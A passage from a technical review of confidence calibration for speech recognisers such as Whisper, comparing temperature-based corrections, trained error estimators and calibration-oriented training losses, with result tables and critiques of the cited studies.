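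The correction therefore needs information besides the score. One option, which Huo and colleagues tested as a baseline, is to use a separate temperature for each noise level. Between −18 and −5 dB, this reduced the ECE of Whisper's token scores only from 0.086 to 0.082. A system in use would also have to estimate the noise level to choose the temperature.

The small gain is surprising because a higher temperature should help considerably in the heaviest noise, where the scores were far too high. Huo and colleagues do not say which data or measure they used to choose these temperatures, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

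### Correcting only the suspect tokens

Huo and colleagues' own method selects individual tokens and lowers their scores. They applied it to the medium-sized English version of Whisper and called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a softmax confidence of at least 0.7. The method uses a small neural network classifier to find such tokens. The classifier's inputs include the token's identity and position, the five highest raw scores, the entropy, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio.

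If the classifier flags a token, a second network uses the same information to choose a temperature for it:

T = 1 + log(1 + exp(u))

Here u is the second network's output. T is always above 1, so the method can only lower confidence. If u is 0, for example, T is 1.69, and the confidence of a flagged token with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 drops from 0.87 to 0.71. An unflagged token with the same scores stays at 0.87.

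The researchers trained both networks together on audiobook recordings with added noise between −18 and −5 dB. The training objective included a smooth version of ECE, so it penalised miscalibration directly. The two networks have 3.4 million parameters in total, and Whisper stays unchanged.

The classifier caught about 70% of the overconfident tokens (its recall), but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident (its precision). The method therefore also lowers the scores of many tokens that need no correction. Huo and colleagues report that the classifier flagged 10–15% of tokens during training, close to the true share of overconfident tokens. That figure can't describe the same data as the other two, because precision and recall are equal when the flagged share matches the true share.

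The test used the 400 R-SPIN sentences at all 29 noise levels. Between −18 and −5 dB, ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036 and NCE rose from 0.064 to 0.192. The share of tokens that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7 fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Discrimination hardly changed, with the equal error rate falling from 28.8% to 27.8%.

Most of the benefit remained when the second network chose one temperature for all the flagged tokens in an utterance instead of one for each token. ECE was then 0.040 and the share of confident errors was 6.5%.

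The results varied widely with the noise level:

| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | NCE before | NCE after | Confident errors before | Confident errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.177 | 0.139 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
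| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | −0.024 | 0.112 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | −0.893 | −0.051 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Between −5 and 0 dB, ECE doubled even though there were fewer confident errors. The method only lowers scores, so some must have ended up below the actual accuracy. Counting confident errors doesn't reveal this, because lowering every score would also reduce the count. Huo and colleagues describe the losses as mild, but the corrected scores had a higher ECE in this range than at −10 to −5 dB, where the noise was heavier.

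One likely cause of the losses is that the training data contained no noise levels above −5 dB. Training on the full range, including clean speech, might prevent them, but Huo and colleagues did not test this. The five highest raw scores also seem to matter. Without them, the method lowered more scores that were already well calibrated, so it worked less well in mild noise.

The 58% improvement also depends partly on pooling. After correction, ECE was 0.036 over the whole range from −18 to −5 dB, but 0.052, 0.061 and 0.135 in the three bands within it. The pooled figure is lower because scores that are too high in one band can cancel scores that are too low in another. If each noise level contributed the same number of tokens, the average of the three bands would fall from about 0.12 to 0.07, an improvement of roughly 37%. Errors remained large in the heaviest noise, where NCE was still slightly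 below zero.

The audio summary contributed little, as the full method reduced ECE by 0.050 and the version without audio reduced it by 0.049. Removing the token's identity had the largest effect, and the reduction in ECE fell to 0.044. Giving the networks the true noise level brought small and inconsistent gains. The correction may therefore depend more on which tokens Whisper tends to get wrong in this kind of noise than on how noisy the recording is.

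The training and test noise were of the same wordless kind, so it is uncertain whether the method would work with other noise. The noise was also fairly uniform within each recording. Their summary covers only the first three seconds, and they suggest that sudden changes in noise might require information about the sound of each token.

The test also involved only one recogniser, and the researchers removed obvious hallucinations before measuring confidence. They did not test the method on accented speech, where it may have less useful information. If an American-trained recogniser hears a New Zealander's "pen" as "pin", the wrong token may look reliable on all three measures: the recording may have little background noise, the entropy may be low and the gap between the top two tokens may be large.

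### Choosing a mapping for the data available

The choice of mapping depends mainly on how many labelled words a team has from the conditions in which it will use the recogniser. A team with none can rank the recogniser's words by softmax confidence or entropy and send the least confident 5% to an editor. It should not treat these scores as probabilities, even after rescaling them with a mapping fitted on clean speech.

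With about 300 labelled words, a team can fit one temperature or the two parameters of a logistic mapping. Histogram binning needs more data. Ten equal bins would contain only 30 words each, and at 85% accuracy each bin's margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. With 5,000 words the margin falls to about 3 points, which makes piecewise-linear or isotonic mapping practical. Because the recogniser's errors on the same speaker's words are related, the team needs more words than this, from many speakers.

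A team with enough labelled data from several conditions can fit a mapping for each, provided the system can tell which condition applies. This is easy for a microphone fixed next to a ventilator. It is harder for accents, because the system would have to ask speakers about their accent or guess it, and if it guessed wrong it would apply the wrong correction. A method like Huo and colleagues' avoids this choice, but its training data should include mild noise and clean speech as well as the difficult recordings.

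The team should then test the mapping on new speakers in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Huo and colleagues' method reduced ECE by 0.105 between −18 and −15 dB but raised it by 0.037 between −5 and 0 dB. If only those two noise levels occurred, the method would increase average ECE once the milder noise was about three times as common as the heavier.

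## Training a separate model to predict errors

A confidence estimator is a separate model trained to predict recognition errors. It can use the decoder's internal values, the competing tokens or the audio itself along with the softmax confidence, so it can give different scores to two words with the same softmax confidence, which a rule that only rescales that confidence cannot do.

Most estimators rely on the recogniser's own signals. *Read What You Hear* (2026) calls this internal evaluation and notes that it takes little computation but is prone to overconfidence because it depends entirely on the recogniser. External evaluation adds another source of knowledge, such as a second speech model. According to Huo and colleagues, developers typically train estimators on clean speech, so good published results may not carry over to noisy speech.

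### How an estimator learns from right and wrong words

In *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) described a procedure that many later estimators follow. They froze the parameters of a trained encoder-decoder and used beam search to produce eight candidate transcripts for each training recording. A program aligned each candidate with the human reference, then labelled matching tokens 1 and substituted or inserted tokens 0. If a doctor says "take fifteen milligrams" and a candidate reads "take fifty milligrams", the labels are 1, 0 and 1.

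For each token, the estimator received the decoder's internal state, a summary of the audio the decoder was focusing on, and a vector representing the token. A layer of 256 units and an output unit turned these into a score c between 0 and 1. The estimator had 0.4% as many parameters as the recogniser. Training reduced the log penalty that normalised cross-entropy is based on.

If 70% of the tokens with the same input values are correct, their average penalty is lowest at c = 0.70, so the estimator learns to predict correctness directly. It also trains on tokens that follow a mistake, whereas this recogniser had trained only with the correct preceding text.

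Because the recogniser stays frozen, adding the estimator cannot change its transcripts or raise its word error rate (WER) on familiar speech. The confidence scores on familiar speech can still get worse, so a team has to check them there too.

Token labels can be misleading. *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the reference is "good morning" and the recogniser writes "go morning". Every token in the output matches a token in the reference and gets the label 1, although "go" is the wrong word. Training on such labels makes the estimator overconfident. Correct tokens are also labelled as errors when the recogniser spells a correct word with different tokens from those in the reference, a problem that *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* addresses. Comparing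 whole words and giving each one a single label removes both problems.

### Creating errors to learn from

A recogniser makes few errors on its own training recordings, so an estimator trained on them has few wrong words to learn from. Li and colleagues trained both models on the same 100 hours of audiobooks, and created more errors by hiding parts of the audio. They had used two masks of up to 40 frames per recording to train the recogniser, and used ten masks of up to 50 frames to train the estimator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, recommend distorting the training recordings enough that the word error rate on them matches the rate on held-out recordings.

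Matching the training data to the conditions of use matters because an estimator learns how common errors are as well as what they look like. Suppose a pattern of input values is three times as common among wrong words as among right ones. If 5% of the training words are wrong, the odds that a word with this pattern is right are 19 to 3, and the estimator scores it 0.86. In a noisy room where 40% of words are wrong, the odds are only 1 to 2, so the score should be 0.33.

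In this example, the estimator would still rank words correctly, because the higher error rate divides every word's odds of being correct by the same number. A change of conditions can therefore ruin the estimator's calibration without affecting its ranking. Real noise also changes the patterns, which can damage the ranking.

Li and colleagues initially found that their estimator ranked words better than softmax confidence but was less well calibrated. On the harder audiobooks, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correct words from 0.927 to 0.962, but normalised cross-entropy (NCE) fell from 0.139 to 0.039. After they used held-out audiobooks to fit a piecewise-linear mapping to each set of scores, the estimator had the higher NCE, at 0.270 against 0.195. A team should therefore expect to rescale an estimator's output as well.

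The estimator helped more when the recogniser used an external language model. Adding this model lowered the WER on the easier audiobooks from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the NCE of softmax confidence after mapping fell from 0.269 to 0.103. The estimator's NCE fell only from 0.350 to 0.337, with the language model's probability as an extra input. The estimator also did better than softmax on newspaper sentences read aloud, with an NCE of 0.280 compared with 0.230. This was a mild test, since the speech was clean and the mapping came from audiobooks with a similar error rate.

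Jia and Van hamme avoided artificial distortion by training their estimator on 100 hours of audiobooks that the recogniser had not been trained on. The training data therefore contained the recogniser's real errors at their real frequency. The drawback is that this transcribed speech could otherwise have been used to improve the recogniser.

### Learning from recordings without transcripts

A team may have many recordings from where it will use the recogniser but no transcripts of them. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used such recordings by taking the frozen recogniser's transcripts of the undistorted audio as references. During training, the recogniser transcribed masked versions of the same recordings, and a program labelled tokens wrong where they differed from the references. These recordings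 made up a tenth of each training batch, and audiobooks with human transcripts made up the rest.

They also trained a language model on text from the new domain and gave its probabilities to the estimator. Phone conversations use different words from audiobooks, but in both, a token is more likely to be right if it is probable in that kind of text.

The recogniser had learned from audiobooks only. Its WER was 9.4% on TED-LIUM, a collection of conference talks, and 28.3% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The word scores compared as follows:

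| Scores | TED-LIUM: equal error rate | TED-LIUM: ECE | TED-LIUM: NCE | Switchboard: equal error rate | Switchboard: ECE | Switchboard: NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.07% | 6.16% | 0.168 | 20.15% | 6.08% | 0.264 |
| Estimator trained on audiobooks | 18.28% | 3.39% | 0.122 | 18.59% | 1.33% | 0.338 |
| Estimator with new-domain information | 16.08% | 1.94% | 0.347 | 14.79% | 0.82% | 0.469 |

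The new-domain information improved both ranking and calibration. On Switchboard, which differs more from audiobooks, the original estimator lowered the equal error rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and the extra information lowered it by another 3.8 points. The researchers report that results on audiobooks did not get worse, and the benefit remained when the recogniser's pretraining had included audio from the new domains.

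The calibration figures, however, also required transcribed recordings. Before calculating ECE and NCE, Li and colleagues fitted a mapping for each set of scores on the human-transcribed development set of each corpus. A team without transcripts could expect the better ranking but not an ECE of 1.94%. The comparison with softmax confidence is still fair, because they mapped its scores in the same way.

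The two calibration measures also give conflicting results for the original estimator on TED-LIUM. Its ECE was lower than softmax's, which is better, but its NCE was also lower, which is worse. A small number of very confident errors could cause this.

Most of the improvement in ranking on TED-LIUM came from the machine-made transcripts, which lowered the equal error rate from 18.28% to 16.41% by themselves. The language model alone raised it slightly, to 18.56%, and helped only in combination with the transcripts.

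Li and colleagues warn that machine-made transcripts give misleading labels if the new speech is too different. Accents could be a particularly bad case. If an American-trained recogniser consistently writes "pin" when a New Zealander says "pen", it will probably write "pin" for both the clean and the masked recording. The program then labels "pin" as right, and the estimator learns to give high confidence to errors it should catch. The method is better suited to errors that appear or disappear with distortion. Neither of the new corpora was used to test it on unfamiliar accents specifically.

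### Scoring a transcript with a second speech model

*Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) turns Whisper itself into a confidence estimator instead of adding a small network to the recogniser. The resulting model, C-Whisper, takes a recording and a finished transcript, and its modified decoder produces a confidence score for each word instead of predicting the next token. Because its only inputs are audio and text, it could in principle score the output of a closed service that doesn't provide token probabilities.

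The smallest version of the Whisper-based estimator was about the same size as a strong conventional estimator. It performed similarly on speech like its training data and better on all eight datasets of unfamiliar speech, so size alone does not explain the advantage. The advantage may come from Whisper's varied training data or from the estimator's direct access to the audio.

The largest version did better still. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it beat the conventional estimator by a substantial margin on every dataset, which makes the approach promising for unfamiliar speech. But beating another estimator does not show that a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right, so a team would have to check that on its own labelled recordings.

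This method requires a second pass over every recording with a large model. That may be acceptable for checking medical records overnight but not for live captions on a phone.

### Partial credit for near misses

Binary labels treat "fifty" for "fifteen" as no better than "banana" for "fifteen". Nagarathna R, Thishyan Raj T and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score*, argue that this confuses the estimator, because a nearly correct word can have almost the same internal values as a correct one. Their method, TruCLeS, replaces the label with a graded target:

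target = average probability of the true tokens × spelling similarity

The target for a recognised word is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the recogniser gave to the tokens of the reference word. The second is the similarity between the two words, which is 1 minus the ratio of letter changes needed to turn one into the other to the word length. Inserted words get a target of 0. Turning "fifteen" into "fifty" takes three changes, so their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57, using the length of the longer word. If the recogniser gave "fifteen" a probability of 0.30, the target for "fifty" is 0.30 × 0.57, or 0.17.

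This target differs from the probability that the word is correct. A correct word that the recogniser scored at 0.60 has a target of 0.60 instead of 1, and a wrong word usually has a target above 0. These two deviations may roughly cancel on one dataset but not on another. Similarity in spelling is also a poor measure of how harmful an error is, since "fifty" and "fifteen" look alike but mean very different doses.

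Nagarathna R and colleagues first tested the method on a Hindi CTC recogniser. They trained the estimator on one corpus, KathBath, and also tested it on another, PB Hindi:

| Scores | KathBath: ECE | KathBath: NCE | PB Hindi: ECE | PB Hindi: NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.0% | −0.282 | 26.1% | −0.190 |
| Estimator with binary labels | 19.2% | 0.153 | 29.2% | 0.108 |
| TruCLeS | 1.1% | 0.297 | 4.8% | 0.192 |

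The improvement largely carried over to the second corpus, though that corpus differed only modestly from the first, with word error rate rising from 11.6% to 18.9%. The estimator trained with binary labels had a higher expected calibration error on the second corpus than softmax confidence, so training an estimator does not guarantee better calibration on new speech.

Unless the researchers calculated ECE in an unusual way, most of the softmax calibration error on KathBath came from scores that were too low. The paper attributes the poor softmax figures to overconfidence, but no score can exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of words that are wrong. With a WER of 11.6%, it can explain at most about 12 of the 27 percentage points.

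For English, TruCLeS used a transducer and an estimator trained on audiobooks. Its expected calibration error was lower than that of an estimator with binary labels, at 1.2% against 9.6% on audiobooks and 1.9% against 2.6% on Common Voice. Its normalized cross-entropy, for which higher is better, was far worse, at 0.260 against 0.690 on audiobooks and 0.301 against 0.701 on Common Voice.

The baseline's NCE of 0.690 and ECE of 9.6% for audiobooks are incompatible under the standard definitions. ECE can never exceed the average log penalty used to calculate NCE. At the recogniser's WER of 3.8%, an NCE of 0.690 implies an average penalty of at most about 0.05, which limits ECE to about 5%. The English results are therefore weak evidence for graded targets. The Hindi results are stronger evidence because both measures support the same conclusion.

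### Using only scores and ranks from beam search

Jia and Van hamme built the smallest of these estimators. Their SR-CEM (Score-Rank Confidence Estimation Module) takes only beam-search scores from the recogniser. For each token, it uses eight numbers: the token's score, its rank, the total scores of the tokens before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. These pass through 64 hidden units to one output, for a total of 641 parameters. A separate version for words has five inputs and 449 parameters. Either version adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per utterance.

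The rank contributed little, although it should help compensate for the low scores that beam search gives to correct tokens that did not come first. Removing it lowered the NCE of token scores on audiobooks only from 0.383 to 0.378, whereas removing the four highest scores lowered it to 0.342. Those four scores already contain much of the same information as the rank.

The researchers trained SR-CEM on audiobooks and then, in a separate experiment, on 20,000 transcribed recordings from Common Voice:

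| Measure | Softmax | SR-CEM trained on audiobooks | SR-CEM trained on Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, tokens, audiobooks | 1.75% | 0.30% | – |
| ECE, tokens, Common Voice | 15.99% | 9.54% | 2.26% |
| Area under ROC curve, tokens, Common Voice | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| ECE, words, audiobooks | 1.67% | 0.35% | – |
| Area under ROC curve, words, audiobooks | 0.931 | 0.899 | – |
| ECE, words, Common Voice | 23.84% | 18.62% | 2.27% |
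| Area under ROC curve, words, Common Voice | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.891 |

For tokens, SR-CEM improved calibration much more than it improved error ranking. For words, the version trained on audiobooks ranked errors slightly worse than softmax confidence did, even on audiobooks. A team could therefore keep using softmax confidence to choose the most doubtful words to show an editor, and use SR-CEM when it needs a probability.

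Training on Common Voice improved both properties for words. Jia and Van hamme write in the text that the recogniser stayed the same in this experiment, but a table caption says it had been trained on Common Voice. The text is probably right, because the calibration results for softmax confidence are identical to those of the original recogniser.

For token scores, training on matching data mattered more than the choice of design. An estimator with about 70,000 parameters that used the recogniser's internal values had an ECE of 12.91% on Common Voice after training on audiobooks, and 2.33% after training on Common Voice itself. The gap between the two designs shrank from 3.4 percentage points to less than 0.1. Design still made a difference for word scores. After training on Common Voice, SR-CEM had an ECE of 2.27%, compared with 5.14% for the best alternative.

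Jia and Van hamme acknowledge that SR-CEM fails when training and test conditions differ greatly, for example when it learns from clean speech and then scores noisy speech. They tested it on noisy and conversational speech only after training it on each. On the dinner party recordings of CHiME-6, SR-CEM reduced the ECE of word scores from 10.79% to 3.42% and barely changed the area under the ROC curve, from 0.828 to 0.829. It also needs beam search and has to be retrained for each language.

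### Conflicting results and weak comparisons

TruCLeS does much worse in the SR-CEM paper than in its original paper, where its NCE for a transducer on audiobooks was 0.260. Jia and Van hamme also trained it for a transducer on audiobooks, but its word scores had an NCE of −0.026 and an area under the ROC curve of only 0.625. On the same transcripts, softmax confidence had an NCE of 0.179 and an area under the curve of 0.908.

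Several differences in set-up could explain the gap. The original work used a recogniser pretrained on public English datasets, while Jia and Van hamme trained theirs on 360 hours of audiobooks. They also made the estimator's layers half as wide and trained for up to 20 rounds instead of 100. Their citation for TruCLeS is to TeLeS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that also uses graded targets but relies on word timings, so it is uncertain how closely they reproduced the original. Their results suggest that the success of TruCLeS depends on the set-up, but do not refute the method.

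The word-level results for two baselines in the SR-CEM paper look faulty. On noisy speech from Libri-Adapt, these estimators, which use internal values, distinguished correct tokens from incorrect ones well, with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.90 and 0.89. For words, the areas dropped to 0.54 and 0.53, barely better than chance. Combining good token scores into word scores should not destroy nearly all the information, so the scores were more likely mismatched with the labels. Only a third baseline, which scores words directly, gives a usable word-level comparison. Its ECE was 0.65%, nearly the same as SR-CEM's 0.64%, and it ranked words better, at 0.924 against 0.891.

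The choice of baseline can also make an estimator look better than it is. Jia and Van hamme left out temperature scaling because one temperature cannot correct scores that are too high for some tokens and too low for others. That is a reason to expect SR-CEM to outperform temperature scaling, but they did not test whether it does. A temperature fitted on the same recordings might have achieved part of the improvement, and Oneață and colleagues found that entropy combined with a fitted temperature was a strong baseline for word scores.

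*Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) trained separate detectors for different kinds of errors in spoken dialogue systems. Its detector for errors in perceiving sound caught 52% of them on average and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other words. The baseline, an entropy score, caught 42% of the errors. The paper also reports that entropy failed on confident errors in clean recordings, which a trained detector could still identify.

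### What each design needs from the new speech

The best published figures often depend on data that a team may not have:

| Estimator | Inputs | Data from the new speech | Result on that speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Internal values and language-model probabilities | Untranscribed recordings and text, plus transcripts to fit the mapping | TED-LIUM word ECE of 1.94%, softmax 6.16% |
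| C-Whisper | Audio and transcript | None for training the estimator | Better than a conventional estimator on all eight unfamiliar datasets |
| TruCLeS | Internal values | None for training the estimator | PB Hindi word ECE of 4.8%, softmax 26.1% |
| SR-CEM trained on audiobooks | Beam-search scores | None | Common Voice token ECE of 9.54%, softmax 15.99% |
| SR-CEM trained on Common Voice | Beam-search scores | 20,000 transcribed recordings | Common Voice token ECE of 2.26%, softmax 15.99% |

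The results cannot be used to rank the designs, because the recognisers, languages and degrees of mismatch differ. The recogniser's word error rate was 9.4% on TED-LIUM and 45.8% on Common Voice, so estimators had far more errors to predict on Common Voice.

A team with no data from the new conditions will probably do best with an estimator trained on varied speech, such as C-Whisper. If it has untranscribed recordings, it can try machine-made transcripts, preferably of speech that the recogniser still gets mostly right. If it can transcribe several hundred words, it should first fit a simple mapping to its existing confidence scores, then test whether an estimator adds anything. With thousands of transcribed recordings, a small estimator like SR-CEM becomes attractive, but the team could also use those recordings to improve the recogniser.

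An estimator's inputs may matter for accents. Whisper's encoder contains detailed accent information, so an estimator that uses internal values or audio could learn that a transcribed "pin" is often wrong when the speaker is a New Zealander. SR-CEM lacks that information, and its inputs may look the same for a New Zealander's "pen" and an American's "pin". But no estimator can learn the link between accent and error without suitable examples in its training data.

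### Scoring whole utterances and missing words

Developers who select recordings for training need a score for the whole utterance. The average of the word scores is a poor substitute. If each of 20 words has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the average score is 0.95, but the chance of a perfect transcript is 36%. The average also ignores words the recogniser left out.

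The energy-based model of Li and colleagues combines information from all the tokens into a single score for the whole transcript. It learns to distinguish human reference transcripts from the recogniser's own candidates. On the harder audiobooks, its area under the precision-recall curve for finding perfect transcripts was 0.679, compared with 0.529 for the recogniser's own score. Averaging the scores of a token-level estimator gave only 0.501, even though that estimator scored individual tokens better than the recogniser did.

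In later tests on unfamiliar speech, Li and colleagues used this model to pick the 200 utterances with the highest confidence scores. On TED-LIUM, 72.1% of all transcripts contained an error. Among the 200 picked, the share was 48.5% using softmax confidence, 25.5% using the model trained on audiobooks, and 18.5% after that model had also learned from the new domain. On Switchboard, the shares for the same three methods were 57.5%, 23.0% and 17.0%.

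Qiu and colleagues addressed missing words directly. Their estimator predicts how many words the recogniser left out at each gap in the transcript, as well as whether each word is correct, substituted or inserted. Adding up these predictions gives an estimate of the WER without a reference transcript:

estimated WER = (D + I + S) / (L + D − I)

The estimated word error rate is (D + I + S) / (L + D − I), where D, I and S are the expected numbers of deletions, insertions and substitutions, and L is the number of words in the transcript. The denominator estimates how many words the speaker said. For a ten-word transcript with an expected 1.5 deletions, 0.5 insertions and one substitution, the estimated error rate is 3 / 11, or 27%.

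The estimator was tested on about 14,000 voice searches and 10,000 synthetic recordings of map queries with rare names. Predicting deletions and whole-utterance correctness, as well as word correctness, reduced the typical error in estimated accuracy from 22.6 to 21.3 percentage points on the searches and from 30.1 to 29.2 on the map queries. These estimates are too rough to judge a single utterance. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) notes that such estimates often depend on a particular recogniser or type of speech.

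Learning to predict deletions and whole-utterance correctness also improved the estimator's word scores. In one map query, the recogniser left out a word and then wrote "absolut" by mistake. With the extra tasks, the score for "absolut" fell from 0.62 to 0.24. The next word, "greene", was also wrong, but its score fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

An estimator can also choose between the recogniser's candidate transcripts, but this can improve or reduce accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues ranked four candidates by their average word score, the WER on the map queries fell from 14.0% to 13.6%. Using an estimator trained only to score whole utterances raised it to 14.4% instead.

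## Changing how the recogniser is trained

Retraining a recogniser can make its confidence scores more accurate, but it also changes the transcripts. Retraining therefore has to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar speech without raising the word error rate (WER) on familiar speech. Developers can change either the training data or the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Both can improve confidence scores, but the best evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from studies of images.

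### Losses that hold probabilities down

Cross-entropy pushes up the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and never pushes it down. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) points out that this push weakens as p approaches 1, so a decoder that already predicts well passes little training signal back to the encoder.

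Label smoothing makes it reverse. It takes a small share λ of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all K tokens:

target = (1 − λ) + λ/K for the correct token, and λ/K for every other token

With λ = 0.1 and Whisper's 51,865 tokens, the correct token's target is almost exactly 0.90, and training pushes its probability back down if it goes higher. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives an equivalent form, apart from constants:

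loss = −log p + (λ / (1 − λ)) × KL(u‖p)

KL(u‖p) measures how far the recogniser's probabilities are from u, the uniform distribution. It grows quickly when any token's probability gets close to zero.

An entropy penalty instead rewards the network for spreading its probability:

loss = −log p − β × H, where H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) compared this penalty with label smoothing and found that both improved a wide range of models.

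Focal loss reduces the weight of tokens that the network already predicts well:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 3, focal loss reduces a token's loss to 0.1% of its ordinary value when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and to 34% when the probability is 0.3. *ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common variant of focal loss works approximately like label smoothing.

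These losses have different best scores. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "fifteen" and "fifty", and a certain sound means "fifteen" either always or 80% of the time:

| Loss | Best score for "fifteen" if always right | Best score if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, λ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.78 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 1 | 0.59 |

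Only cross-entropy has its minimum at the calibrated score of 0.80. The other losses have their minima at lower scores, which helps when overfitting has pushed the scores too high by a similar amount. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network through Euclidean Distance* (2024) adds a calibration term to focal loss and proves that the combination gives better probabilities than focal loss alone.

A setting that suits one vocabulary may not suit another. With an entropy penalty of β = 0.1, the training loss for a token that is always right is lowest when the network gives that token a probability of about 0.81, if it can spread the rest evenly over all of Whisper's other tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the loss is lowest at 0.99995. For language models, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing improves calibration much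 less when the vocabulary is large. This could matter for recognisers that use a language model as the decoder.

Speech researchers have adapted these losses to transcripts. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes a form of label smoothing that moves some of the correct token's target probability to tokens one or two places away in the transcript. It reduced character errors by nearly 3% and spread the output probabilities more widely.

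For CTC models, *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition* (2023) applies an entropy penalty to the possible alignments between frames and tokens. The WER of a small model fell from 7.7% to 7.2% on one test set and from 21.8% to 20.8% on another. However, the penalty may do little for word confidence, because uncertainty about which frame "fifteen" appears in is different from uncertainty about whether the word is "fifteen".

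### Training on calibration error directly

A developer could also add the expected calibration error (ECE) to the loss. Ordinary ECE is awkward to minimise because it jumps when a score crosses a bin boundary. A soft version keeps the same formula but lets each word belong partly to several bins, so a word scored 0.79 might count 55% towards the bin below 0.8 and 45% towards the one above. Small changes in the scores then produce small changes in the loss.

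Huo and colleagues used this loss with a weight of 10, compared with 1 for cross-entropy, but they trained only their correction networks with it and left Whisper unchanged. Their results therefore don't show the effect of training the whole recogniser this way.

Training with a calibration loss is likely to cause two problems. First, giving every word the average accuracy as its score would bring ECE to zero, so the loss also needs cross-entropy or another term that rewards separating right words from wrong ones. Second, the recogniser makes few errors on its own training recordings. If it gets 99.9% of the training tokens right, a calibration loss on those tokens rewards scores near 0.999, which would be far too high in heavy noise. The developer should therefore compute the calibration loss on recordings kept out of the rest of the training.

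### How the losses compare in tests

The most direct comparison uses photographs of text. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, trained text readers with several losses and measured the accuracy and calibration of whole outputs. ASTER and TRBA are two such readers, and MDCA is a differentiable calibration loss:

| Loss | ASTER, English: accuracy | ECE | TRBA, English: accuracy | ECE | TRBA, Chinese: accuracy | ECE |
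|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.27% | 3.82% | 85.51% | 3.88% | 56.23% | 10.78% |
| Label smoothing | 84.35% | 0.99% | 84.12% | 1.59% | 56.16% | 1.25% |
| Entropy penalty | 76.33% | 7.25% | 85.64% | 1.31% | 55.40% | 3.42% |
| Focal loss | 84.94% | 1.79% | 85.34% | 1.36% | 56.78% | 9.74% |
| MDCA | 85.09% | 2.18% | 85.98% | 1.50% | 56.85% | 9.97% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.06% | 0.69% | 86.45% | 0.36% | 56.55% | 0.72% |

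Label smoothing improved calibration in all three tests but lowered accuracy on English by about a percentage point. Focal loss and MDCA hardly helped on Chinese. The entropy penalty worked well for TRBA, but it lowered ASTER's accuracy by nine points and made its calibration worse, so a developer cannot assume that a loss that works for one network won't harm another.

Peng and colleagues' own method spreads probability over plausible mistakes instead of over the whole vocabulary. For a recording of "fifteen milligrams", it might give some probability to "fifty milligrams" and none to "banana milligrams". One model supplies transcripts that sound similar, and a language model supplies ones that fit the context. The added loss is weighted in proportion to 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct transcript. This factor is 0.02 at p = 0.9 and 0.64 at p = 0.2, so hard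 recordings get much more smoothing.

On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin speech dataset, this reduced the ECE of whole-sentence scores from 22.75% to 2.21% for an attention decoder and from 20.20% to 2.47% for CTC. The share of perfectly transcribed sentences fell from 58.81% to 57.36% for the attention decoder, or by about 104 of the 7,176 test sentences, and from 58.14% to 57.44% for CTC. The main speech results were compared only with the uncorrected recogniser, so a fitted temperature might have achieved much of the improvement without changing any transcripts.

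The method also improved calibration on images unlike the training data. When the researchers blurred the English photographs, the method reduced TRBA's ECE from 19.10% to 2.45% and left its accuracy at about 42%. They did not run a similar test on speech.

A larger study casts doubt on the need for special losses. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE on unfamiliar images for seven of the eight tasks, with similar accuracy, and neither worked as consistently alone. But after the researchers rescaled the scores, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Better calibration on unfamiliar images often came with worse calibration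 on familiar ones.

### What regularisation did to a recogniser's scores

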